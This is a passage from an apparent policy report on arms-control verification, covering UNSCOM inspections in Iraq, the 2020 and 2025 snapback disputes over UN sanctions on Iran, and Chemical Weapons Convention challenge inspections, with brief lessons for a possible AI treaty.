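Before a surprise visit, a team studied a plan of the site based on aerial photographs. It then took a roundabout route so that its Iraqi escorts could not guess the target. On arrival, inspectors told the workers to stay, and helicopter crews watched the perimeter for anyone removing equipment. The United States also lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude surveillance aircraft. UNSCOM chose the sites for each flight and kept the film, so its analysts did not have to depend on images that governments chose to share.

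The early visits produced the most dramatic finds. In June 1991 an IAEA team glimpsed trucks carrying calutrons, giant electromagnets that enrich uranium, into a barracks at Abu Ghraib. Guards kept the team out until the trucks had gone. American satellites followed the trucks to a base in Fallujah, and inspectors chased them as they left it, while soldiers fired warning shots over the inspectors' heads. The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s, but Western photo analysts had largely forgotten the method. In September another team found nuclear weapon design documents in a Baghdad building. Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in the car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

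After 1992, surprise visits repeatedly found nothing. In 1996, Tucker partly blamed Iraqi counterintelligence. Iraqi agents bugged hotel rooms and offices, tapped telephones and placed spies inside UNSCOM's Baghdad operation. Iraq also insisted on fifteen hours' notice before helicopter flights, supposedly to stand down its air defences. Tucker's explanation fits some sites that inspectors found suspiciously clean, but it now looks incomplete. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons in 1991 and often had little left to hide beyond documents and components.

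When inspectors found banned items, they supervised their destruction or removed them. The nuclear figures below come from Garry Dillon, a former leader of the Action Team, in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace collection. The other figures come from UNSCOM.

| Programme | Items that inspectors eliminated or removed |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 48 operational long-range missiles; 6 mobile launchers; 60 fixed launch pads, 32 of them unfinished; 30 chemical warheads |
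| Chemical | 38,537 filled and empty munitions; 690 tonnes of agent; over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients; 426 pieces of production equipment |
| Biological | Al Hakam, the main production plant; equipment from other sites |
| Nuclear | Over 50,000 square metres of factory floor; about 2,000 weapons-related items; over 600 tonnes of special alloys; all highly enriched uranium fuel |

Access and effort both mattered to the nuclear result. In the 1980s, the IAEA's ordinary safeguards in Iraq took about ten inspector-days a year and missed the weapons programme. Between May 1991 and October 1997, the Action Team spent more than 5,000 inspector-days there in total.

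Ongoing monitoring began on a large scale in 1994. Cameras at dozens of factories sent footage to a control room in Baghdad, and sensors sampled the air for chemicals. Inspectors put serial numbers on equipment that had both civilian and military uses, such as fermenters, and returned regularly to check that it was still in place and properly used. The Action Team also visited more than 60 sites with no known nuclear link because they had machinery that could support nuclear work.

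Monitoring seems to have changed Iraq's behavior. UNMOVIC, which later replaced UNSCOM, reports in its retrospective *Observations and Lessons Learned* that Iraq hid several banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993. Iraq stopped them once monitoring was fully running, and resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Ritter, who had run UNSCOM's unit on Iraqi concealment, writes in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament* (2000) that UNSCOM uncovered secret missile-technology deals with Russia, Ukraine and Romania before Iraq could complete them.

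### The hidden biological programme

Iraq came closest to keeping its biological weapons secret. Two weeks before the first biological team reached the Salman Pak laboratory in August 1991, Iraqi workers demolished the key buildings, bulldozed the site and burned the files. For almost four years inspectors suspected a weapons programme without being able to prove it.

UNSCOM's best evidence came from comparing what Iraq had imported with what inspectors could account for. Suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. Iraq replied that the missing 17 tons had gone to four regional health clinics, all of which had burned down in riots after the war.

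Three facts contradicted this story. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of such media a year, so 17 tons would have lasted them more than eighty years. Most of the types Iraq had bought were not those that hospitals use for diagnosis, but they were suitable for growing anthrax. And growth media spoil soon after opening, so hospitals buy packages of a kilogram or less, while Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. At Al Hakam, which Iraq described as a plant for animal feed and pesticide, inspectors also found a spray drier that made particles so fine that they would not settle on crops but could lodge deep in human lungs.

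UNSCOM put this evidence to the Security Council in April 1995, and by the middle of the year Iraq had conceded that it had run a biological weapons programme, though it still denied filling any weapons. In August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who headed Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq tried to limit the damage by leading UNSCOM to a chicken farm, supposedly Kamel's, where crates held about 40 tons of documents, computer disks and components. It now admitted filling 25 missile warheads and 157 bombs with biological agents. UNSCOM blew up Al Hakam in June 1996.

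Inspectors had already forced Iraq to abandon its denial before Kamel defected, but they could not have worked out from growth media how many bombs Iraq had filled. His defection led Iraq to admit the number, and it also produced most of the documents. Tucker suggests that the inspectors' discoveries may have helped cause the defection by creating tensions within the regime, but this is speculative, since Kamel was also feuding with Saddam's son Uday. Kamel also told UNSCOM that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. He was largely right, but inspectors had no way to confirm it.

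### Why the inspections broke down

The main technical obstacle was Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in the summer of 1991. Iraq admitted to it in March 1992 and claimed to have kept no records. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq had declared 48 operational missiles, held back 85, and declared none of its biological weapons. Resolution 687 required destruction under international supervision so that no one would have to rely on Iraq's own account.

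Inspectors closed many of the gaps by digging up fragments. The British minister Tony Lloyd told Parliament in December 1997 that UNSCOM could account for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq was known to have acquired (Hansard, 1997). Chemical and biological agents were harder to trace. UNSCOM could not confirm what had happened to Iraq's VX, a nerve agent, or to several hundred artillery shells of mustard agent. *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war, quotes UNSCOM's 1997 view that Iraq was deceiving inspectors to keep "limited but significant" banned capabilities.

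The IAEA was more satisfied than UNSCOM. In October 1997 it reported that it had a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme and had found no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of bomb material. Nuclear weapons need large plants and scarce materials, so inspectors can rule out a nuclear programme with more confidence than they can rule out a few vials of bacteria. The IAEA also accepted that searching a whole country would inevitably leave some uncertainty. UNSCOM was less able to accept this, because its evidence was worse and Iraq had lied to it for longer.

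Meanwhile the Security Council was dividing. France and Russia wanted to end the inspections and lift the sanctions, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure. Each confrontation made the next threat of force harder to organise. *Iraq*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), observed during the 1998 crisis that Iraq backed down whenever force looked likely but won concessions over time. Agreements in 1996 and 1998 slowed visits to sensitive sites by adding extra experts and diplomats. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* reproduces the 1998 agreement, which covered eight presidential sites, and Resolution 1154, in which the Council threatened the "severest consequences" for violations.

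Two former inspectors give different reasons for Iraq's decision to stop cooperating. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace collection, Terence Taylor points to the divided Security Council and the fading threat of serious force. Dillon, in the same collection, argues that Iraq's motive to cooperate was "shattered" by a statement that sanctions would stay as long as Saddam Hussein held power, whatever Iraq did. American officials had taken that position in public. The two explanations are compatible, since by 1998 Iraq had less reason to fear punishment and little prospect of earning sanctions relief.

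American policy does not explain away Iraq's failure to account for its weapons, however. Independent experts reviewed the evidence at Iraq's request between February and July 1998, and they too concluded that Iraq had not met its obligations on VX, missile warheads and biological weapons.

Iraq suspended cooperation in August 1998 and stopped it in October. Inspections resumed briefly, but in December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still obstructing them, and he withdrew his staff. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq for about 72 hours in Operation Desert Fox. Ritter objects that they used Butler's report to justify the attack before the Council had discussed the report, and without the Council's authorisation. The bombing penalised Iraq for obstruction, but it also ended the inspections it was supposed to support, because Iraq refused to let UNSCOM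 back in.

### The espionage dispute

UNSCOM's links with American intelligence did further damage. Iraq had long accused it of spying, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that US agencies had used UNSCOM's operations to listen in on Iraqi communications. According to the Arms Control Association, it was not immediately clear how much UNSCOM knew. Ritter writes that Desert Fox drew extensively on information from inspections to target palaces and security sites.

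UNSCOM could hardly have worked without national intelligence, which had led it to some of its best early finds. Disarmament was also hard to separate from spying on the regime. Iraq used its security services to conceal weapons, so an inspector who traced the concealment also learned how those services operated. That knowledge was useful to governments that wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and once they appeared to have used it, Iraq's complaint gained credibility with other Council members. UNMOVIC's retrospective concludes that an inspection body must both be independent and look independent.

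### UNMOVIC, 1999–2003

In March 1999, a UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed Iraq's disarmament. Most of its members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. IPS reported that the panel found the bulk of Iraq's banned weapons gone, but some chemical and biological items unaccounted for. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the panel wanted future monitoring to be "if anything, more intrusive". An extract from the Acronym Institute shows that the panel left the Security Council to work out how to make Iraq accept this, which it called the "fundamental question".

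In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors directly to make the commission more independent. Three of the five permanent members abstained on the resolution. It offered only to suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated, whereas Resolution 687 had promised to lift the export ban. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost three more years.

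Iraq let inspectors return in November 2002, when the United States was threatening war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq* describes their new powers under Resolution 1441, which included unrestricted access to presidential sites and private interviews. UNMOVIC arrived with a database of about a million entries and sorted about 100 unresolved issues into 29 groups. In less than four months, it found no stockpiles and supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

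Some of UNMOVIC's work supported Iraq's claim that it had destroyed and buried its 157 biological bombs in 1991. UNMOVIC watched workers dig up the remains, and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports that these remains and UNSCOM's earlier finds accounted for 128 of the bombs. The inspectors left in March 2003, days before the invasion.

### What disarmed Iraq

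After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American, British and Australian team, searched the country for banned weapons. In 2004, under Charles Duelfer, previously UNSCOM's deputy chairman, it reported finding a small number of old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. A 2021 review in The Conversation treats the group's findings as a vindication of the inspectors.

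The critics of the 1990s judged inspections by whether they could account for every weapon. Ritter argued in 2000 that this was the wrong standard. He thought Iraq was already "qualitatively" disarmed, with no useful arsenal and no working means to produce one, and that monitoring could guard against a revival. The Survey Group's findings support his main point. But the demand for a full account was also useful, because inspectors exposed the biological programme by refusing to overlook 17 tons of growth media. A body that checked only for obvious production capacity might have accepted Al Hakam as an animal-feed plant.

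Iraq secretly destroyed most of its undeclared weapons itself, including the 85 missiles. Inspectors deserve some of the credit, because Iraq had first meant to keep these weapons and destroyed them the same summer inspectors were uncovering its nuclear secrets. The timing suggests that it feared being caught. Inspectors were more directly responsible for eliminating the declared chemical stocks and much of the production base. Wartime bombing had left important parts of that base standing, and Iraq was trying to save what it could.

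Sanctions are harder to assess. They limited Iraq's money and imports, and the hope of ending them gave Iraq a reason to tolerate inspectors. The years from 1999 to 2002 offer a rough test, because the inspectors had gone while sanctions remained, though increasingly leaky. Iraq resumed banned missile work in that period but did not restart large-scale production of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. So inspectors had probably held back the missile work, while sanctions may have been enough to hold back the rest. The loss of its factories could also explain why Iraq did not restart production, and four years is too short to separate the two causes.

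The inspections were much better at disarming Iraq than at convincing other governments that it had disarmed. Iraq had to prove that it had no banned weapons left, but it had destroyed the evidence that might have proved this. The remaining doubt helped the American and British governments make their case for war, and the question was settled only after an occupying army searched the country.

### An unlikely model for other treaties

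UNMOVIC's retrospective calls the inspectors' authority to go anywhere at any time "unlikely to be a blue print for future inspections", because that authority came from a military defeat and a united Security Council. It adds that even with such powers, inspectors depended on the host country's cooperation, and that Iraq exploited every split among the Council's permanent members.

The United States and China would have to accept inspections voluntarily, so the drafters of an AI treaty cannot count on powers like UNSCOM's. They could more easily borrow its material balance, which depended on suppliers' records at least as much as on surprise visits, and apply it to sales of AI chips. A laboratory that deleted a banned model and its training logs without witnesses would leave inspectors with much the same doubt that Iraq did when it secretly destroyed weapons. Supervising the deletion would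 help less than supervising the destruction of a missile, because the laboratory could have kept a copy.

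## The snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

In the 1990s, any permanent member of the Security Council could keep the embargo on Iraq in place by vetoing its removal. The governments that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wrote the same power into a formal rule, known as snapback. The Council would lift its sanctions on Iran, but they would return automatically if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach and the Council did not vote to keep them lifted. The United States tried and failed to use the rule in 2020. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and most Council members accept that the sanctions came back. Russia and China deny this, and they have stopped the Council from supervising the sanctions.

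### The 2015 deal

On 14 July 2015 Iran agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The deal limited how much uranium Iran could enrich and to what level. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons typically use about 90 percent. Iran also agreed to rebuild its Arak reactor so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, and to let the IAEA monitor key centrifuge parts for 20 years. In return, the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions in January 2016.

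The table compares some of the main limits in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* with Iran's position just before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The figures for Iran's position come from a statement by the E3 (2025), a group made up of Britain, France and Germany, and from *Iran* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council.

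| Limit in the deal | Duration | Iran's position by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment to 3.67 percent at most | 15 years | Enrichment to 60 percent |
| Stock of 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride (about 203 kg of uranium) | 15 years | 48 times the limit |
| 5,060 first-generation centrifuges for enrichment at Natanz | 10 years | Thousands of advanced centrifuges |
| No enrichment at the underground Fordow site | 15 years | Enrichment at prohibited sites |

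Under the deal, a participant with a complaint took it to a Joint Commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could then take up to 15 days more. Either side could also ask a three-member Advisory Board for a non-binding opinion, alongside the ministers' review or in place of it. The Commission had a final five days to consider that opinion. The whole process took at most 35 days, unless the parties agreed to extend it. A complainant that was still dissatisfied and thought the breach amounted to "significant non-performance" could stop carrying out its own side of the deal, notify the Security Council, or both.

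In practice Iran had only the first of these remedies, because a notification could only restore sanctions on Iran. When the United States left the deal in 2018, it faced no UN penalty. In an AI treaty between the United States and China, each country would be both a likely accuser and a likely target, so neither would readily let the other restore penalties unilaterally.

### How the rule reversed the veto

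The Security Council unanimously endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in Resolution 2231 on 20 July 2015. Under paragraphs 11 to 13 of the resolution, snapback begins when a state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance. The Council then has 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, "all of the provisions" of six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The notifying state can halt the process by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved.

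The resolution does not define "significant non-performance", and the notifying state does not need a finding from the IAEA or anyone else. One government's complaint therefore replaces both the non-compliance finding and the decision on how to respond, two steps that had taken months or years in earlier cases.

Under snapback, a complaint against Iran would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which required nine votes and no veto. The United States, Britain or France could make a complaint and then veto the resolution. Germany had no veto, but its complaint could still succeed if a permanent member vetoed the resolution or if seven of the fifteen members withheld their support. Russia and China, which had voted for this rule, could no longer protect Iran with their vetoes.

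Russia and China had accepted snapback for one country and for a limited time. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal came into effect, and the Council would then close Iran's nuclear file. Snapback would end too, unless a state had already used it. The Council also decided, in paragraph 27, that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state. Treaty drafters could still copy the rule, but this history suggests they cannot assume Russia and China would accept it again.

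The Council also protected companies by not applying restored sanctions retroactively to contracts signed before the sanctions returned, as long as the work was consistent with the deal and the resolutions. This made it safer for firms to trade with Iran after 2016, but it also weakened the penalty.

### The American attempt in 2020

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In August 2020, the United States asked the Council to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to end that October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States. On 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council under the snapback rule.

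The American ambassador, Craft (2020), made the legal case in *Letter dated 21 August 2020*. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States as one of the "JCPOA participants". Paragraph 11 gives the right of notification to any "JCPOA participant State", a phrase that excludes the EU because it is not a state. Craft argued that the drafters had therefore thought about who should hold the right, and could have restricted it to states still carrying out the deal but did not. She added that the deal was a political arrangement with no legal force, so leaving it broke no law and could not change the text of a Council resolution.

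Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, including Britain, France and Germany, wrote to its president that the United States had lost the right to trigger snapback when it withdrew from the deal, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). The *Letter dated 20 August 2020* (2020) from Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa and Tunisia stressed that the notification had to come from a participant in the deal. On 25 August the president, Indonesia's ambassador Dian Triansyah Djani, said he was "not in the position to take further action".

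Under paragraph 11, the Security Council president "shall" put forward a draft if nobody else does. A diplomat quoted by The Himalayan Times argued that this duty did not apply because most members thought the process had never begun. An American spokesperson replied that the members' disagreement had no legal effect, according to TRT World (2020). In September, the United States declared that the sanctions were back. The UN Secretary-General took no steps to restore them, almost no other government applied them, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

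Craft's reading is reasonable for paragraphs 10 and 11 alone, but it fits poorly with the rest of the procedure. In paragraph 13 the Council asked Iran and "the other JCPOA participants" to try to resolve the issue during the 30 days. The deal also required a complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to use the dispute stages, but the United States had given up its seat on the Joint Commission. Its 2018 order was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA". The episode showed that an automatic rule still depends on officials and governments agreeing that someone has triggered it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, warned at the time that the quarrel could lead some states to question the validity of UN sanctions.

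### The European notification in 2025

Iran kept to the deal for a year after the American withdrawal, then breached it in stages from May 2019. In July it went over the stockpile limit and enriched uranium to 4.5 percent. By April 2021 it was enriching to 60 percent. It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol and cut back the IAEA's monitoring. The E3 started the deal's dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 but suspended it. Talks to bring back the United States and restore the limits collapsed in 2022.

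After the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors. By then Resolution 2231 was due to expire in four months. In July the E3 offered to support a single extension of the snapback deadline if Iran resumed direct talks with the United States, complied with its safeguards agreement and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. Iran did not accept, and on 28 August the three governments notified the Council. They wanted the process to finish before October, when Russia would hold the Council's presidency.

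Russia and China proposed a six-month extension instead. The Russian draft called for talks but did not mention Iran's safeguards duties, according to *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025). On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA's Rafael Grossi agreed in Cairo on arrangements for new inspections. The text stayed secret, and the two sides described it differently. The Europeans considered the agreement too weak because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites.

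No Council member had proposed a resolution within ten days, so South Korea, as president, drafted one to continue the sanctions relief. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and South Korea and Guyana abstained. It needed nine votes to pass, so it would have failed even without the vetoes of Britain, France and the United States. The Russian and Chinese proposal for an extension also failed. Sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, so some sources date their return to 28 September.

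In 2025, UN officials treated the snapback rule as having worked. As the E3's *Letter dated 20 November 2025* (2025) points out, the Secretariat notified all UN members and put the sanctions lists back online. A UN official later told the Council that the sanctions "were re-applied on 27 September 2025". The Secretariat had done neither for the United States in 2020.

### A committee without a chair

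Snapback restored the text of the sanctions but not the people needed to supervise them. Resolution 1737 created a committee of all fifteen Council members to oversee the sanctions, and Resolution 1929 created a panel of up to eight experts to investigate violations. Both had stopped work after the 2015 deal. The committee needed a chair and the panel needed members, but Russia and China could block the appointments because sanctions committees decide by consensus. Some analysts had predicted this problem before the sanctions returned.

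By September 2026 the committee still had no chair and could not work, according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. The dispute had also delayed agreement on who would lead the Council's other committees. Pakistan suggested settling those posts separately. In April the Secretariat had proposed eight experts for the panel, and diplomats said China and Russia had rejected all of them.

Council members who recognised the sanctions could still hold meetings. In March 2026 the United States, then president of the Council, called one to hear the sanctions committee's regular 90-day report. Russia and China objected that no such committee existed. The Council voted 11 to 2 to proceed, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to a UN record.

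The same majority could not extend the expert panel's mandate. Resolution 1929 had created the panel for an initial year, and snapback had not restored Resolution 2224, the last resolution to extend it. The panel therefore needed a new mandate in September 2026, before it had any members. On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend it for a year, which received 11 votes in favour and 2 abstentions (Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026)). Britain's ambassador compared this with Russia's veto in March 2024, which ended fourteen years of expert monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea.

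Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member. In her statement to the General Assembly on 1 October, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, MacIntosh conceded that the panel would no longer operate and that this would make the Council's task harder. On the same day the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said that Washington would set up a multilateral panel outside the Council, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reported that he did not explain how it would work. One model is the team that the United States and ten partners formed to monitor North Korea after the 2024 veto. Such a team can publish evidence, but Russia and China can dismiss it as the work of their rivals.

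### What the sanctions have changed in practice

There is little evidence on whether states are applying the restored sanctions, and most of it comes from governments with a stake in the dispute. Waltz told the General Assembly that Iran had exported arms to Russia, Venezuela and countries in Africa. He also said the United States had information that Russia delivered fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. If so, the delivery would probably have violated the ban on heavy weapons sales in Resolution 1929, although Russia does not accept that the ban is in force. Britain accused Russia of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine, but Russia was doing so long before snapback.

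These claims are plausible, but without an expert panel no UN body can check them properly. They also cannot show how much snapback changed, because some of the alleged trade may have happened before it. A fair test would compare shipments before and after September 2025, but the governments making the accusations have not published such a comparison.

The economic effect is also hard to isolate. *UN Iran Sanctions at Risk of 'Snapping Back'*, a briefing for the law firm Skadden (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025), describes the UN measures as asset freezes, limits on certain investments, and restrictions on military, nuclear and missile goods. The UN had never banned purchases of Iranian oil. The United States had already restored its much broader sanctions in 2018, and China was still buying most of Iran's exported oil despite them. But snapback gave the EU and Britain a legal basis to bring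 back wider measures of their own, so it cost Iran more than the UN measures alone would have.

### Are the sanctions legally in force?

Iran, Russia and China argue that the E3 had lost the right to complain. The Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote in July 2025 that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants by failing to deliver the promised economic benefits after the American withdrawal and by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. The three states also argue that the E3 skipped the deal's dispute stages. A document circulated at the UN (2025) treats a referral through those stages as the necessary starting point for snapback.

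The third argument is that Resolution 2231 has expired. Iran Daily's *Iran, China, Russia affirm termination of UNSC Resolution 2231* reports a joint letter in which the three governments declared that all the resolution's provisions ended on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme ended with them. Gholamhossein Darzi, Iran's deputy ambassador to the UN, added in October 2026 that the Council's failure to act in September 2025 could not make an invalid procedure valid.

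The argument that Resolution 2231 expired in October can succeed only if one of the other arguments does. Under paragraph 9, the Council does not end its consideration of Iran's nuclear program on the October deadline if the earlier sanctions have returned. The resolution therefore expired on schedule only if the notification of 28 August was invalid and the sanctions never returned.

The E3 have a much better claim to standing than the United States had in 2020. They never left the deal, they kept their seats on the Joint Commission, and they held back the relief promised for 2023 only after Iran had breached the main nuclear limits. They can consistently argue that a state loses the right to complain by leaving the deal, but not by falling short of some of its promises. Otherwise either side could block the other's complaint by accusing it of a breach. Iran still has a real grievance, because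 the E3 had promised economic benefits that most European companies were too afraid of American penalties to provide.

The dispute over the earlier stages is more evenly balanced. The E3 reply that they started the procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator acknowledged this the same day, but they then suspended it for more than five years. However, paragraph 11 requires only a notification, and in paragraph 10 the Council only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedures first. The old complaint also mattered because by 28 August it was too late to start again. The 35 days of dispute stages and the Council's 30 days would have ended on 1 November, two weeks after the expiry. To finish in time, the E3 would have had to restart by 14 August.

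The text therefore favours the E3, though this can be disputed. No court has ruled on the matter, and a ruling might not help much if Russia and China rejected it.

### Whether the threat restrained Iran

From 2016 to 2019 Iran complied with the deal under the threat of snapback. But it was also receiving sanctions relief for much of that time, and afterwards it hoped that Europe would make up for the American withdrawal, so nobody can tell how much the threat contributed. The result is clearer for 2019 to 2025. Iran exceeded the limits on its nuclear programme while the threat remained in force, so the threat did not keep it in compliance.

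The threat of snapback may still have slowed Iran's breaches. Iran raised its enrichment level in steps, stopped short of 90 percent and stayed in the NPT. But it had other reasons for caution, including fear of an Israeli or American attack and the wish to keep something to trade in talks with the United States.

The last weeks offer stronger evidence. Iran had let inspectors return to its Bushehr power plant by 26 August 2025, two days before the notification, and reached the Cairo agreement twelve days after it. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted Iran to offer something, though less than the Europeans wanted. Iran could not meet one of their conditions, direct talks with the United States, without American agreement. The Arms Control Association reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian said American officials had not turned up to a planned meeting, and Araghchi suggested that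 France could not get the United States to approve a framework for an extension. The E3 say that Iran never engaged seriously with their offer.

The threat was also weaker than its designers had intended, because the United States had already imposed the heaviest economic penalty. In the terms of Downs and his co-authors, Iran had less to lose by the time it began to cheat. If the United States had not reimposed its sanctions, Iran would have risked much more by exceeding its limits in 2019.

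### A single penalty that worked only once

The E3 could restore all of the UN sanctions or none of them. Notifying the Council about enrichment to 4.5 percent would have brought back the same six resolutions as notifying it about enrichment to 60 percent. Iran had also said, and the resolution recorded, that it would treat any restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments. So in 2019 the E3 had to tolerate a small breach or risk losing the whole deal over it. They tolerated it, as Iran could expect them to, and Iran's next steps went further. By the time the breaches were serious enough to justify snapback, little of the deal was left to save.

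Between 2006 and 2010 the Council had added sanctions gradually as Iran continued to enrich uranium. A snapback rule could have restored them in the same order, starting with the ban on nuclear and missile supplies, then the wider asset freezes, and finally the arms ban if Iran continued. Iran might have ignored the early penalties too, but the E3 would have had a smaller penalty to use in 2019 besides a complaint that they soon suspended. Under a graded rule, a government might decide it can tolerate the first penalty, but that is a less serious problem than a penalty so large that nobody uses it for six years.

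The E3 could use the snapback rule only once. Using it ended the sections of Resolution 2231 that had lifted the sanctions and created a channel for approving Iran's nuclear purchases. Iran suspended the Cairo agreement and, according to Iran International, told the UN on 18 October that it would no longer carry out any of its commitments under the deal. Lifting the sanctions again would take a new Council resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Iran therefore cannot count on relief even if it complies, and Russia and China tell it that there are no sanctions left to lift.

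Not all of this loss came from using snapback. If the E3 had done nothing, the rule would have expired three weeks later and left them with no threat. The expiry date forced them to choose just when inspectors had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium and the state Iran was supposed to negotiate with had bombed it. An extension on the terms the E3 offered would have preserved the threat and given inspectors time to return. The six-month extension proposed by Russia and China would also have allowed more time, but it would not have committed Iran to admit inspectors to the bombed sites.

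## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Snapback made sanctions return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, had already applied a similar rule to inspections. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory, and inspectors will go unless the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop them. But no government is known to have requested one, even in Syria, where the United States, Britain and France instead bombed suspected chemical weapons sites in 2018.

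### Making the request

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the rules, and its *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives more detail. Only a member state can request an inspection, so OPCW officials who suspect a breach must wait for a government to act. The requesting state writes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It identifies the suspected state, the rule that state may have broken, the size and type of the site, and the inspection team's point of entry. It must also supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. The Director-General checks that the request is complete but does not judge whether the suspicion is reasonable.

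The Council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping one takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, so absences and abstentions help the inspection go ahead. The accuser can send the exact location after the rest of the request, so the Council's 12 hours to decide may run out before its members know which site it is. No state has a veto, so Russia, which protected Syria in the Security Council, could not have stopped a challenge inspection in Syria without 30 other votes.

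### From notice to entry

The Director-General must tell the accused state which site will be inspected at least 12 hours before the inspectors are due to arrive in the country. UNSCOM, by contrast, could enter any site in Iraq without notice. No inspector may be a national of the accusing or accused state. The accusing state can send an observer, and if the accused state refuses to admit them, this must be recorded in the final report.

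The treaty gives an accused state up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the requested area. If the state objects to the boundary drawn in the request, it has 24 hours to propose another, which must enclose the whole of the requested area. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country. The two sides can then negotiate there for another 72 hours, which completes the 108, after which the accused state's boundary becomes final. With the minimum notice, a state can therefore take five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in.

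| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour |
| Executive Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request |
| Accused state learns the location | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival in the country |
| Accused state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after the team's arrival |
| Team reaches the site boundary | 36 hours after arrival (24 for a declared facility) |
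| Team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more |
| Preliminary report | 72 hours after the team returns to base |
| Draft final report, then final report | 20 days, then 30 days |

The vehicle records are supposed to stop the accused state from removing evidence during the delay. Once inspectors reach the boundary, they film the exits and can check departing vehicles. They can also take air, soil and waste-water samples from a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the boundary. But they may not search people or private cars leaving the site, and with the minimum notice the state has 24 hours before it must start keeping the vehicle records. In that time it could remove papers or a few flasks, though not a production line without being seen.

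The delay matters more for some chemicals than for others. A forensic team found traces of sarin and mustard agent in a Kurdish village more than four years after Iraqi aircraft bombed it (Greengarden, 2020, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Chlorine, by contrast, evaporates and disperses quickly, leaving very little to find.

### Managed access

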